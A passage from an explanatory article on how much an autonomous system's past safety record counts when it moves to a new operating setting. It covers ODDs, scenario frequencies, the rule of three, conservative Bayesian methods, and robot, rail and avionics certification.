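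Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, expresses such a description as logical statements. His example has three: the road is a motorway, no pedestrian is present, and the speed is no more than 60 km/h. Each is true or false at a given time and place, and the vehicle is inside its ODD only while all three are true. Shakeri also objects that what the standards call an "ODD taxonomy" actually classifies the world in which any vehicle might drive. An ODD belongs to one vehicle and changes whenever the engineers change the sensors. This matters for transfer because a second shuttle with cheaper cameras would have a different ODD on the same street.

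### Why the list is not enough

ISO distinguishes the ODD, which describes the vehicle (here, the shuttle), from the target operational domain (TOD), the conditions that the vehicle will actually meet in service (here, at the port). ISO defines the TOD as a set of conditions, which can include heavy rain but can't show how often it occurs. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) instead treats the TOD as a probability distribution over scenarios, because a system's failure rate depends on how often it meets each kind of scenario. A scenario here is a short sequence of events, such as a shuttle approaching a crossing while a cyclist overtakes it.

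A hypothetical example shows how much the scenario frequencies matter. The shuttle fails once in a million ordinary scenarios and once in a thousand adverse ones, which have heavy but permitted rain. Adverse scenarios make up 1% of the total in the town and 20% in the port.

| Scenario | Failure rate | Share in town | Share in port | Failures per million scenarios, town | Failures per million scenarios, port |
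|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 80% | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| Adverse | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 10 | 200 |
| All | | | | about 11 | about 201 |

The overall failure rate rises roughly 18-fold, from about 1.1 in 100,000 to about 20 in 100,000, although the shuttle is the same. Both places are entirely inside its ODD, so an assessor who only checked that the ODD permitted the port's weather would find nothing wrong.

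The assessor can do this calculation only if the company knows the failure rate for each kind of scenario. Suppose the company had logged 11 failures in a million scenarios without noting the weather. The assessor could not tell from that total whether the shuttle failed more often in rain or equally often in all weather, and so could not tell whether the extra rain in the port would make a difference. A company that may want to move its system should therefore record the conditions of every journey, including journeys without failures.

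*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about deployed AI systems in general. A claim about a system's performance includes the conditions that applied when it was tested, and a claim that covers more conditions needs more evidence. "The shuttle fails 11 times in a million scenarios" is therefore incomplete until the company adds "in the town".

### Estimating how often each condition occurs

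The company can estimate the port's TOD from weather statistics, traffic counts and records of how people use the route. It could also have a person drive a van fitted with the shuttle's sensors along the route for several months.

Separate frequencies for each condition are not enough, because they don't show how often conditions occur together. If it rains 20% of the time and is dark 40% of the time, it could be both rainy and dark anywhere from 0% to 20% of the time, and that combination may well be what makes the cameras fail. The number of combinations also grows quickly with more factors and values. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, use five factors with two values each (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), which makes 32 combinations. Ten factors with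 three values each would make 59,049.

Most of those combinations will be rare, so a log can easily miss them. If a combination occurs in one out of 10,000 scenarios, a log of 10,000 independent scenarios has a 37% chance of not containing it. To deal with scarce data, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues start from a range of plausible assumptions about the frequencies, update each with the observations, and report the result as an interval. A wide interval means the company needs more data from the new setting.

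They then measure how much the TOD differs from the scenarios used in testing. One of their measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences in frequency across all the combinations. A distance of 0.05 means the two distributions differ by at most five percentage points on any group of conditions.

This distance is a useful check on whether the tests resemble the port, but it doesn't reflect how dangerous each condition is. If the share of adverse scenarios in the invented example rose from 1% to 3%, the distance would be only 0.02, yet the failure rate would nearly triple. A much larger shift between harmless conditions, such as from cloudy to sunny mornings, might not affect the failure rate at all. An assessor should check which conditions differ before being reassured by a small distance.

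The direction of the move also matters. In the worked example from 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao move a car from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. They use this fall to justify 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. With that and some other assumptions about the failure rates, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for about as much as 120 in summer. Most of the winter evidence is lost even though the move is in the favourable direction, with the same car on the same roads. The 90% is also a judgment that somebody has to defend. Summer may bring less rain but more cyclists, and the smaller adverse share supports the claim only if the definition of "adverse" accounts for cyclists.

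### Conditions the system has never met

The next step is to list the conditions at the port that the town didn't have. Some will be new, such as lifting bridges or sea fog. Others will be new combinations of familiar conditions. The shuttle may have driven on wet roads and on cobbles, but never on wet cobbles on a slope, where it would need far longer to stop.

Suppose these new scenarios make up 1% of the total in the port, and the shuttle fails in them at a rate *q*. If the other 99% keep the mix in the table, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.0002008 + 0.01 × *q*. This is about 2 in 10,000 if the shuttle never fails in the new scenarios, and about 1 in 100, roughly fifty times higher, if it always does. The town record doesn't help narrow this range because it includes none of these scenarios.

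Engineers may still have good reasons to think that *q* is low. They might know that the shuttle's radar works in fog and that the software slows the shuttle down whenever the cameras' view is poor. This argument from the design may be strong, but the company has to make it openly and test it in fog, and can't present the two years in the town as the evidence.

The calculation also shows when a new condition is rare enough to ignore. If the regulator tolerates one failure in 10,000 scenarios, a new condition that makes up 1% of them must have a failure rate below 1 in 100, even if the shuttle never fails anywhere else. A condition that occurs once in ten million scenarios adds almost nothing to the total, however badly the shuttle handles it, but it still matters if a failure there would be far more disastrous than the others.

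### Checking that the safety measures still work

The calculation so far covers failures but not what happens after them. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything in the real world, so a road vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre that ends in what Khastgir defines as a "stable and stopped condition".

A safety measure can work as designed and still stop protecting people when operating conditions change. In the town, the shuttle pulls onto a wide verge, but in the port it might stop in a tunnel with lorries behind it. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes the fallback that engineers claim at design time from the fallback that the evidence supports in a particular scene, where the road shoulder may be blocked or the sun may be dazzling a camera. An assessor can apply the same distinction to every measure on the shuttle by asking what it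 depends on, such as grip for emergency braking or a mobile signal for help from a remote operator.

The most important item on this list is the safe state. A metro train or a robot arm bolted to a factory floor can usually stop, so its designers can respond to almost any fault by cutting the power and applying the brakes, without needing to know exactly what has gone wrong. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so enough of its equipment must keep working after a fault. (A small drone may be able to drop onto farmland, but not onto a city street.) Evidence that one system shuts down reliably therefore does little to show that another system, which has to keep operating, is safe.

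Cutting the power to a humanoid robot that balances on two legs does not make it safe, though this is less obvious because the robot looks as though it could simply stop. Suppose a robot's controller fails once in 10,000 hours, and a separate monitor catches 999 of every 1,000 failures and cuts the power. On the fixed arm, if its brakes hold, only the failures that the monitor misses are dangerous, about one in 10 million hours. On the balancing robot, cutting the power causes a fall, so every failure either brings the robot down or leaves it moving out of control. A potentially dangerous event therefore occurs once in 10,000 hours, a thousand times as often as on the arm with the same controller and monitor.

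False alarms only interrupted production on the arm, but on this robot they would cause more falls, some of which could hurt someone. Making the monitor more sensitive could therefore make the robot less safe. The designers could add a mechanism that lowers the robot gently to the floor, but they would need new evidence for it because the arm had no such mechanism.

### Safety standards for humanoid robots

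The existing robot standards were mostly written for machines that can stop safely. An IEEE study group (2025) found that most of them assume the robot is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. The Robot Report stressed that the group's document was meant to identify gaps in the standards and was not itself a standard.

The third edition of ISO 10218-1, published in February 2025, sets safety requirements for industrial robots (ISO, 2025). According to a proposal for a new standard on BSI's website, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes machines that must balance actively, and ISO 13482 excludes robots in industrial workplaces. A company using a humanoid robot in a warehouse could therefore comply with parts of several standards without any of them covering the risk of the robot falling.

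ISO 25785-1 is meant to close this gap. Its draft scope covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes robots on two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. ISO had a working draft in June 2025 and had begun consultation on a committee draft by June 2026, but it does not seem to have published the standard by early October 2026. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would put completion in mid-2028. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards body.

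Even when finished, the standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it will leave out robots under continuous human remote control. A second part will set requirements for fitting the robot into a particular application. For other settings, the draft refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 on service robots, whose revision was in its approval phase at ISO in June 2026. A humanoid's record in a closed warehouse would be weak evidence for its safety in a shop, because warehouse workers can learn to keep their distance from a robot that might fall, while a toddler in a shop will not.

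### From closed metros to open railways

Driverless trains keep their safe state in a new setting but lose another protection. ORR, Britain's rail regulator, uses an international scale of automation from grade 0, where the driver runs the train on sight, to grade 4, where the train runs unattended. Cities including Milan and Singapore have grade 4 metro lines.

IEC 62267, the safety standard for these metros, applies to trains on an "exclusive guideway", according to a summary by SIST (2010), the Slovenian standards body. It covers only the requirements that make up for the missing driver or attendant. The text from IEC (2009), the international body for electrical standards, has headings for segregated track, physical barriers and devices that detect intruders or obstacles. On a closed metro, then, fences and platform doors provide much of the protection that a driver would provide by watching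 the track ahead.

On an open line, people, animals and cars can get in front of the train, so something on board or beside the track has to detect them in time. *D38.4* (2026), a report from Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, describes a trial between the Dutch cities of Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. Engineers fitted an existing train with stereo cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to read signals and detect obstacles. The train completed 49 runs at grade 4. Staff at a centre in Utrecht could monitor the train and take over by remote control if the conditions for unattended running no longer held.

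The track on this line allows 125 km/h. With steady braking of one metre per second squared, a train at that speed needs about 600 metres to stop, compared with about 140 metres at 60 km/h. A stopped train is as safe for its passengers as a stopped metro, but a train travelling at 125 km/h can't stop in time for someone on the track unless it detects them from more than half a kilometre away. A metro's record contains almost no evidence about this kind of detection, because the fences made it unnecessary. It may contain good evidence about doors, braking and automatic speed control. The trial's 49 runs show that the whole chain of functions can work on a real line, but they are far too few to show how often the system would miss a person at dusk.

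The metro engineers' method transfers to open lines better than their evidence does. They list everything the driver used to do and decide what will do it instead, and engineers on an open line can follow the same steps with a longer list. As part of this work for automated train operation, Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) identifies dangers from failures in three main modules and derives safety requirements from them. In April 2026, it still listed open points that affected safety, and the safety team did not know whether anyone had planned the work of adding these requirements to the system's specification.

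### When two settings are too different

There is no obvious general threshold at which an old record becomes useless, but some findings should make an assessor stop relying on it. The clearest is a new condition whose unknown failure rate could decide the outcome, as *q* did in the port. If the shuttle would be acceptable at one plausible value of *q* and unacceptable at another, the decision rests on an assumption about *q*, and the old record distracts from that.

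It is also a bad sign if nobody can estimate how often the adverse conditions occur. The company might be able to collect the missing data before launch, but until then it can't say whether the failure rate will double or rise eighteenfold.

Losing a safe state is more serious, because the old safety argument depended on it. That argument also loses its basis when a protection in the surroundings, such as the metro's fences, is gone and an untested part of the system has to take over. In both cases, the assessor should treat the old record as evidence about individual parts and expect a new argument for the whole system. A change in the weather alone would rarely justify redoing so much.

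### Deriving operating conditions from data

All of this depends on a good description of the operating conditions, and experts may not know how those conditions interact. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the ODD from records of operation. For each recorded state, the paper's program gives a condition x a score that is 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance from it. It combines these scores with the formula α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…, so any condition close to a recorded state gets a high combined score. Conditions that score above a chosen threshold count as inside the ODD. If engineers supply examples of conditions that must stay outside, the program reduces the influence of nearby records until those examples score low enough.

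Christensen and colleagues tried this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, whose true ODDs they already knew. Over 99% of the test points that the program accepted were inside the true ODD. But at the threshold they had calibrated, it accepted only 59% of the valid points for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recorded states didn't cover large regions of the ODD. Rejecting valid points is safer than accepting invalid ones. A simpler method, which stretches a boundary around all the data, wrongly accepted 55% of test points from a region that should have been excluded. The new program accepted 4% of them, and about half a percent after it had received examples from that region.

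The main limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the result shows where data are plentiful, not where operation is safe. If the shuttle often drove too fast through fog without an accident, the program would include fog at that speed. The program also removes repeated records before it draws the boundary, so it doesn't reflect how often each condition occurs. Their formal definition of similarity between two ODDs ignores both frequency and danger. Under that definition, the town and the port in the table would count as similar.

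An assessor could still use the program to build an ODD from the town's records and then check logs from the port against it. The share of port scenarios that fall outside it would be a rough estimate of how much is new. That estimate would need a correction, because a threshold like the one in the aircraft test also rejects up to about 10% of familiar scenarios.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, start from hazards instead. For a car that parks itself, they trace the possible causes of a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, back to measurable conditions like fog, low light or a wet surface. They then run simulations, and a program learns the limits from the results. The resulting ODD takes danger into account, but the learned limits can be strange. With the same limits on lighting,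 fog and sun angle, the rules in their example permit speeds up to about 44 km/h, exclude speeds between that and about 57 km/h, and permit higher speeds if the rain stays below a certain level. An engineer would have to find out whether 50 km/h is more dangerous than 60 km/h or whether the simulations included too few runs at the higher speed.

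## Calculating what an old safety record is worth

To work out how much an old safety record counts in a new setting, an assessor needs to know more than how the two settings differ. She first needs to know what the record shows about the original setting, and it often shows less than people expect.

### What a record without failures shows

Suppose the driverless shuttle has run for 10,000 hours in the dry inland town without a failure. Its failure rate could be one failure per million hours or one per 20,000, since either would probably have produced the same clean record. But at one failure per 1,000 hours, the shuttle would almost certainly have failed by now.

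After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three." To derive it, let *p* be the chance of failure in each trial (here, each hour). If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any *p* that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, so the largest *p* they can't reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the left side is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so *p* is about 3/n. For the shuttle, the bound is 3 in 10,000 per hour.

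Turned round, the rule gives the amount of failure-free operation needed to support a target.

| Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One machine running non-stop | 1,000 machines running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

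A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company needs over 50% more hours to reach the same bound. The rule assumes that the software stays the same, that future hours will resemble past ones, and that somebody notices every failure.

The test is hard to pass even for a good system. A system that exactly meets the target has a 5% chance of completing the required hours without a failure, and one that is ten times better has a 74% chance. A failed test therefore doesn't show that a system misses its target.

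### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is a one-in-a-billion chance per hour, although it formally excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this target is reasonable. It still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure across 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

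They then ask what someone with no prior opinion about a program should conclude after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. They calculate that the chance of it running for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of a thousand more, and an even chance of a billion more requires having already seen a billion. Someone who wants an even chance of a million hours, but can only test for a thousand, essentially has to believe the program is that reliable before the test starts.

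Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In one command and control system, reaching an early level of reliability took testing equal to 22 times the average interval between failures. By the time that interval was nearly four times as long, total testing had reached 70 times the new interval. In another group of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

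Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), which Salako and colleagues cite for the point that such targets require an impractical number of failure-free runs. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop also accepts that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but not at a level low enough for systems like avionics.

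Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. The company would replace the software repeatedly in that time, and strictly speaking, each new version would need its own 275 million miles.

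### Confidence from earlier projects

If testing can't provide the necessary confidence, a regulator who has certified several simple systems might look to the method that produced them. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much to trust a method that has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects. For someone with no other information, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so the eleventh project has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand would take 998 successful projects.

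This is bad news for incremental certification, and the formula is probably too generous. It assumes the new project is similar to the old ones, but the paper points out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Its example is whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to building one that carries out the pilot's commands electronically. The formula also counts a project as a success only if the product reached the required reliability. Ten drones that have flown for two years without an accident haven't shown that they would meet an airliner's target, so they don't count as ten successes for this purpose.

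Combining a good method with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but according to Littlewood and Strigini the improvement isn't dramatic. Early projects may still show regulators which tests expose faults, but the number of past approvals is weak evidence about the next system.

### Stating only the beliefs one can defend

Since tests alone can't provide enough evidence, an assessor also needs to include what she already believes about a system, while guarding against wishful thinking. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before she sees the evidence. Littlewood and colleagues object that assessors can rarely justify one. An assessor may have good grounds for being 80% sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, but none for choosing one exact distribution out of the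 infinitely many that fit this belief.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the statement. It updates every prior distribution that fits the statement on the evidence and gives the least favourable result.

An example from Salako and colleagues shows how this works for a single system. The developers of a driverless car are 90% confident that it causes a fatal accident no more than once in 10 billion miles. They want to claim, with 95% confidence, a rate of no more than one in 100 million. The worst prior that fits puts the 90% at exactly one in 10 billion, the highest rate the developers' statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above one in 100 million, where the car would be too dangerous but a long test would be least likely to expose it. After *n* miles without a fatal accident, the confidence is

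0.9 × (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ].

This calculation reaches 95% confidence after about 75 million miles, a quarter of the 300 million that the rule of three requires. The reduction comes from the developers' starting confidence of 90%, which they have to defend with evidence about how they designed and checked the car. If they can't, the 75 million figure can't be relied on.

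### A new system believed to be no worse

In 2020, Littlewood and colleagues applied the method to a new system that replaces an old one. They asked how much an assessor can conclude about the new system's safety if they have some confidence that it is "no worse than the existing system".

An old system's safety record provides very little assurance about a new system that hasn't been tested. Suppose the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the new system fails as often as the old one and a 10% chance that it fails every time. Its expected failure rate is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about one in ten.

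Passing tests quickly rules out the possibility that the new system always fails. In a slightly less favourable example, where the assessor is only 99% sure that the old system's failure rate is one in 1,000 or better, the worst-case expected rate starts at 0.111. Ten successful tests reduce it to about 0.005, and a thousand reduce it to 0.00104. But it never falls below 0.001, because a new system that is no worse than the old one could still fail just as often.

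An assessor can get below this floor if she has reason to think the old system might contain no dangerous faults. If she gives a fault-free system a 50% chance, 10,000 successful tests reduce the expected rate to 0.000037. That belief may be defensible for a simple program that shuts down a reactor, but hard to defend for a camera network that has to recognise pedestrians.

An assessor who is certain that the new system is at least as good as the old one might use the old system's full range of likely failure rates as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that this seemingly cautious choice is too optimistic once tests begin. Where the old system would have been terrible, the new one might be only moderately bad, and a moderately bad system passes more tests than a terrible one. Success in the tests should therefore remove less doubt than this assessor thinks.

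In 2021, Salako and colleagues extended the approach to cover changes in the environment as well as the system, and confidence in a particular bound. They stress that "better" can mean several things. An assessor may believe that B is an improvement however reliable A is, or only that B is probably better overall. These two beliefs can support quite different claims.

### The two-setting example

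The most recent version, published in August 2026 by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, is the source of the earlier example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving. Let *x* be its failure rate per scenario in winter and *y* its rate in summer. The assessor states three beliefs:

- She is 80% confident that *x* is at most 1 in 10,000.
- She is 80% confident that *y* is at most 1 in 10,000.
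- She is 90% confident that *y* is no greater than *x*, because adverse scenarios are rarer in summer.

She wants to claim that *y* is at most 1 in 1,000. The car has completed *m* winter scenarios and *n* summer scenarios without a failure. For any pair of rates, the chance of this record is

L(x, y) = (1 − x)ᵐ(1 − y)ⁿ.

For a given prior, her confidence in the claim is a ratio of two averages. The denominator is the average of L over all pairs. The numerator is the same average, but with L set to zero for pairs where *y* is more than 1 in 1,000. The formula takes the lowest value of this ratio among all priors that satisfy her three beliefs.

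With 200 summer scenarios and no winter record, the published confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, after which it levels off. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so the method gives an assessor a reasoned way to count part of the winter record instead of all or none of it.

The direction of this result is plausible, but the confidence figures seem too high. The table shows one prior that satisfies all three beliefs, where "inadequate" means a rate just above 1 in 1,000.

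| Possible truth | Winter rate | Summer rate | Prior probability | Chance of 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good in both | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 0.887 | 0.621 |
| Inadequate in both | just above 1 in 1,000 | just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.301 | 0.030 |
| Perfect in winter, inadequate in summer | 0 | just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.819 | 0.082 |
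| Useless in winter, good in summer | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The winter rate is low enough in the first and third rows, which add up to 80%. The summer rate is low enough in the first and fourth rows, which also add up to 80%. Summer is worse than winter only in the third row, so the probability that it is no worse is 90%. The confidence is 0.621 divided by the sum of the last column, or about 0.85.

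The worst case can't be better than the result from any prior that fits the beliefs, and this prior gives 0.844, so the worst case can't be 0.899. Without the winter record, the same prior gives 0.827. It is also the prior that Salako and colleagues' 2021 formula treats as the worst for beliefs of this form. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit their proof, so it is unclear whether they made a further assumption or a mistake. Until someone explains the difference, an assessor shouldn't rely on 0.899. The exchange rate is more reliable. Under the 2021 formula, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones.

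### Why more old evidence stops helping

The table also shows why confidence levels off. Winter driving provides evidence against the second row, because a car that is inadequate in both seasons would probably have failed in a long winter. It provides no evidence against the third row, because a car that is perfect in winter will have a clean winter record however badly it would do in summer. Once the second row is negligible, the main remaining doubt is the 10% chance that summer is worse, and only summer driving can reduce that.

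Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues write that the limit depends on the assessor's beliefs and thresholds, not only on the number of old scenarios. Under the 2021 formula, however, confidence can eventually fall instead of leveling off. With 200 summer scenarios, it peaks at about 0.858 when the winter record reaches roughly 2,200 scenarios. At 10,000 winter scenarios, it is about 0.755, lower than with no winter record.

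This happens because a very long clean record becomes evidence against the first row too. A car that fails once in 10,000 scenarios has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 without a failure, while a perfect car is certain to. The record therefore makes it more likely that the car is perfect in winter, and under the worst-case prior such a car is inadequate in summer.

Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this, since experience rarely suggests that a system that excels in one setting will therefore be inadequate in another. They reply that the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule it out. If the worst case looks absurd, she may have left out something she knows and can justify, and she should add it. But the worst case may also be an extreme version of something plausible. For example, a car tuned closely to winter driving could be worse in summer because of that tuning.

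The old record doesn't save much testing. With the same beliefs and the 2021 formula, the assessor would need about 1,730 failure-free summer scenarios to reach 95% confidence if she had no winter record, and about 1,470 if she had the most helpful winter record possible.

Littlewood and colleagues concede that worst-case results can be too conservative to use directly in a safety argument, but suggest using them to check more optimistic models. If another method gives much more credit for an old record, an assessor can calculate how confident she would have to be that the new system is no worse than the old one for the worst-case method to give the same credit. She can then ask whether anyone could defend that level of confidence.

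### When the new setting may be worse

The 2026 example is unusually favourable to transfer, since only the season changes, and conditions improve. Incremental certification usually involves harder conditions, as when a company moves its shuttle from a dry town to a rainy port, or puts a drone's network on an airliner after retraining it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave for future work the case where the software and the setting change together.

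The old record soon becomes useless as confidence in "no worse" falls. Once that confidence is below the assessor's confidence that the car meets its engineering goal (80% in the example), its exact value no longer affects the result. Salako and colleagues show that 79% gives the same answer as 50%. With 200 summer scenarios, adding a record of 1,000 clean winter scenarios lowers the worst-case confidence from 0.827 to about 0.765. The assessor should then give the old record no credit and test the system in its new setting.

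Even a 10% doubt that the new system is no worse than the old one can cancel the advantage of having an old record. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor has a full prior for the old system and 90% confidence in "no worse". It then takes 100,000 failure-free runs to bring the worst-case expected failure rate down to about 1.1 in 10,000. A conventional test would establish that rate as a 99% bound in about 40,000 runs, although a 99% bound and an expected rate aren't the same measure.

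If everyone agrees that the new setting is harder, "no worse" is false. The assessor could instead try to defend the claim that the failure rate there is at most *k* times the old one. By the rule of three, *m* failure-free scenarios in the old setting would then imply that the failure rate in the new one is at most about 3*k*/*m*. In the earlier invented example, the shuttle's failure rate was about 18 times as high in the port as in the town. To support a port target of one failure in 100,000 scenarios, the company would need about 5.4 million failure-free scenarios in the town.

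The company would also have to justify the figure of 18. A record without failures can't show which conditions are more dangerous, so the company would need another source, such as simulation or tests in heavy rain.

Safety evidence supports stronger claims when it comes from a harder setting than the one the system is meant for. Salako and colleagues describe a stress test in which difficult situations occur more often than they will in service, but each situation is otherwise the same. If the system fails more often in difficult situations than in others, its overall failure rate in the test will be at least as high as in service, so a test without failures supports a strong claim that service will be no worse. A company could therefore use a record from the port to support operation in the town much more easily than the reverse.

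A regulator still has good reason to start an unproven shuttle in the easier setting and not in the port, because its failures will do less harm. But this order, the safest for the public, produces the evidence that transfers least well. Closed tracks and simulators can help if their rain affects the cameras as real rain does. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical about stress tests for software, because its failures tend to come from unusual combinations of events rather than from a load that an engineer can increase.

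### What the log leaves out

The calculations so far treat all failures alike, and many logs don't record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine how much this missing information matters in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Their example is a monitor that checks a driverless car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger.

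Until the monitor fails, every version of the calculation requires the same amount of evidence, whether or not the log distinguishes between the two types of failure. After one failure, the amounts required can differ enormously. In one case, the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure, and the assessor wants to regain the 95% confidence she had before it. If she knows which type of failure it was, she needs about 10 trillion further decisions without a failure. If she knows only that a failure happened, the calculation requires roughly a thousandth as many.

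The smaller number is misleading. The assessor's beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor's rare failures are nearly all false alarms. If that is so and the failure was a missed danger, it is strong evidence that this monitor isn't a good one. If her beliefs allow for a good monitor that never misses a danger, a single miss reduces her worst-case confidence to zero, and no amount of later success can restore it. To avoid this, she needs evidence that even a good monitor will sometimes miss dangers and sometimes raise false alarms.

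So a company with a crude log could appear to deserve more confidence than one that recorded the same failure in detail. For old records that lack these details, Salako and Muhammad suggest that the assessor calculate the confidence for every possible split between false alarms and misses, and use the lowest. This protects her from overconfidence, but the record may then justify little confidence in the company's system. Logging the type of failure from the start would have been better.

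Even a detailed log can be hard to interpret. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, so how they label the event depends on how good the simulation is.

Long records also tend to contain many similar events. A shuttle that completes 10,000 scenarios during one dry summer has undergone far fewer than 10,000 independent tests. Salako and Muhammad allow for this by letting the assessor doubt that successive results are independent. In their example, if the assessor has any such doubt, confidence rises at first as failure-free decisions accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because a monitor that fails too often could produce the same record over a long easy stretch.

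Their results apply only between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. A company that retrains its network every month therefore has at most a month of direct evidence for each version. To use the earlier months, it needs a separate argument that no update made the system worse.

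## Certifying learned components, starting with small ones

No company can run an airliner's software for billions of hours before asking for approval, so aviation regulators look mainly at how engineers wrote the software. This method requires that someone can explain why each part of a program is there. Nobody can do that for a trained network, so regulators are looking for another method, beginning with small networks that do modest jobs.

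### The approval of hand-written software

Engineers start with the aircraft. They work out what would happen if each function failed and set the function's DAL accordingly. They also break the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for each system and then for each piece of software. The industry guidelines ARP4754A and ARP4761 cover this stage.

Another standard, DO-178C, covers the software itself. Suppose a program has to warn the pilot within one second if the aircraft falls 200 feet below its selected altitude. Engineers break that high-level requirement into low-level ones, such as reading the altimeter ten times a second and comparing the average of three readings with the limit. They then implement each low-level requirement in a few lines of code. A reviewer can follow any line back to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to its code and tests, a property called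 traceability. A line that serves no requirement is a warning sign, because it may make the program do something nobody asked for.

The DAL determines how much of this the developer has to do. At level A, tests must show that every condition in every decision can change that decision's outcome on its own. At level C, the tests only have to run every statement in the program. At level D, the developer tests the program against its high-level requirements, but needn't trace the code to low-level requirements or measure how much of the code the tests ran.

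### Where a learned component breaks the chain

According to the FAA, training a neural network breaks the traceability between its requirements and its weights. No engineer can derive a particular weight from a requirement such as "spot a light aircraft at one kilometre", or look at that weight and explain which requirement it serves.

The first and last steps of the chain still work for a trained network. Engineers can set the DAL, because it depends on the harm a failure would do and not on how the software works. The FAA treats a trained network as a mathematical function, and programming that function into a computer as ordinary engineering, so an inspector can check that the aircraft runs exactly the network the developer trained. But the inspector can't trace that network back to what the aircraft needs.

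Measuring how much code the tests ran doesn't help either. The program that runs a network repeats the same few arithmetic operations, so testing it on a handful of pictures can run nearly every line. That would show that the arithmetic works, but not whether the network handles pictures of aircraft in haze correctly. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* notes that current practice requires comprehensive tests of typical input ranges, which are hard to define for many learned systems, and that it has no rules for training data.

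Failure analysis has a similar problem. Engineers can list the ways a valve might fail (stuck open, stuck closed, leaking) and trace the effects of each. But the FAA warns that engineers may not identify a network's abnormal behaviour this way, and that it may not even be identifiable.

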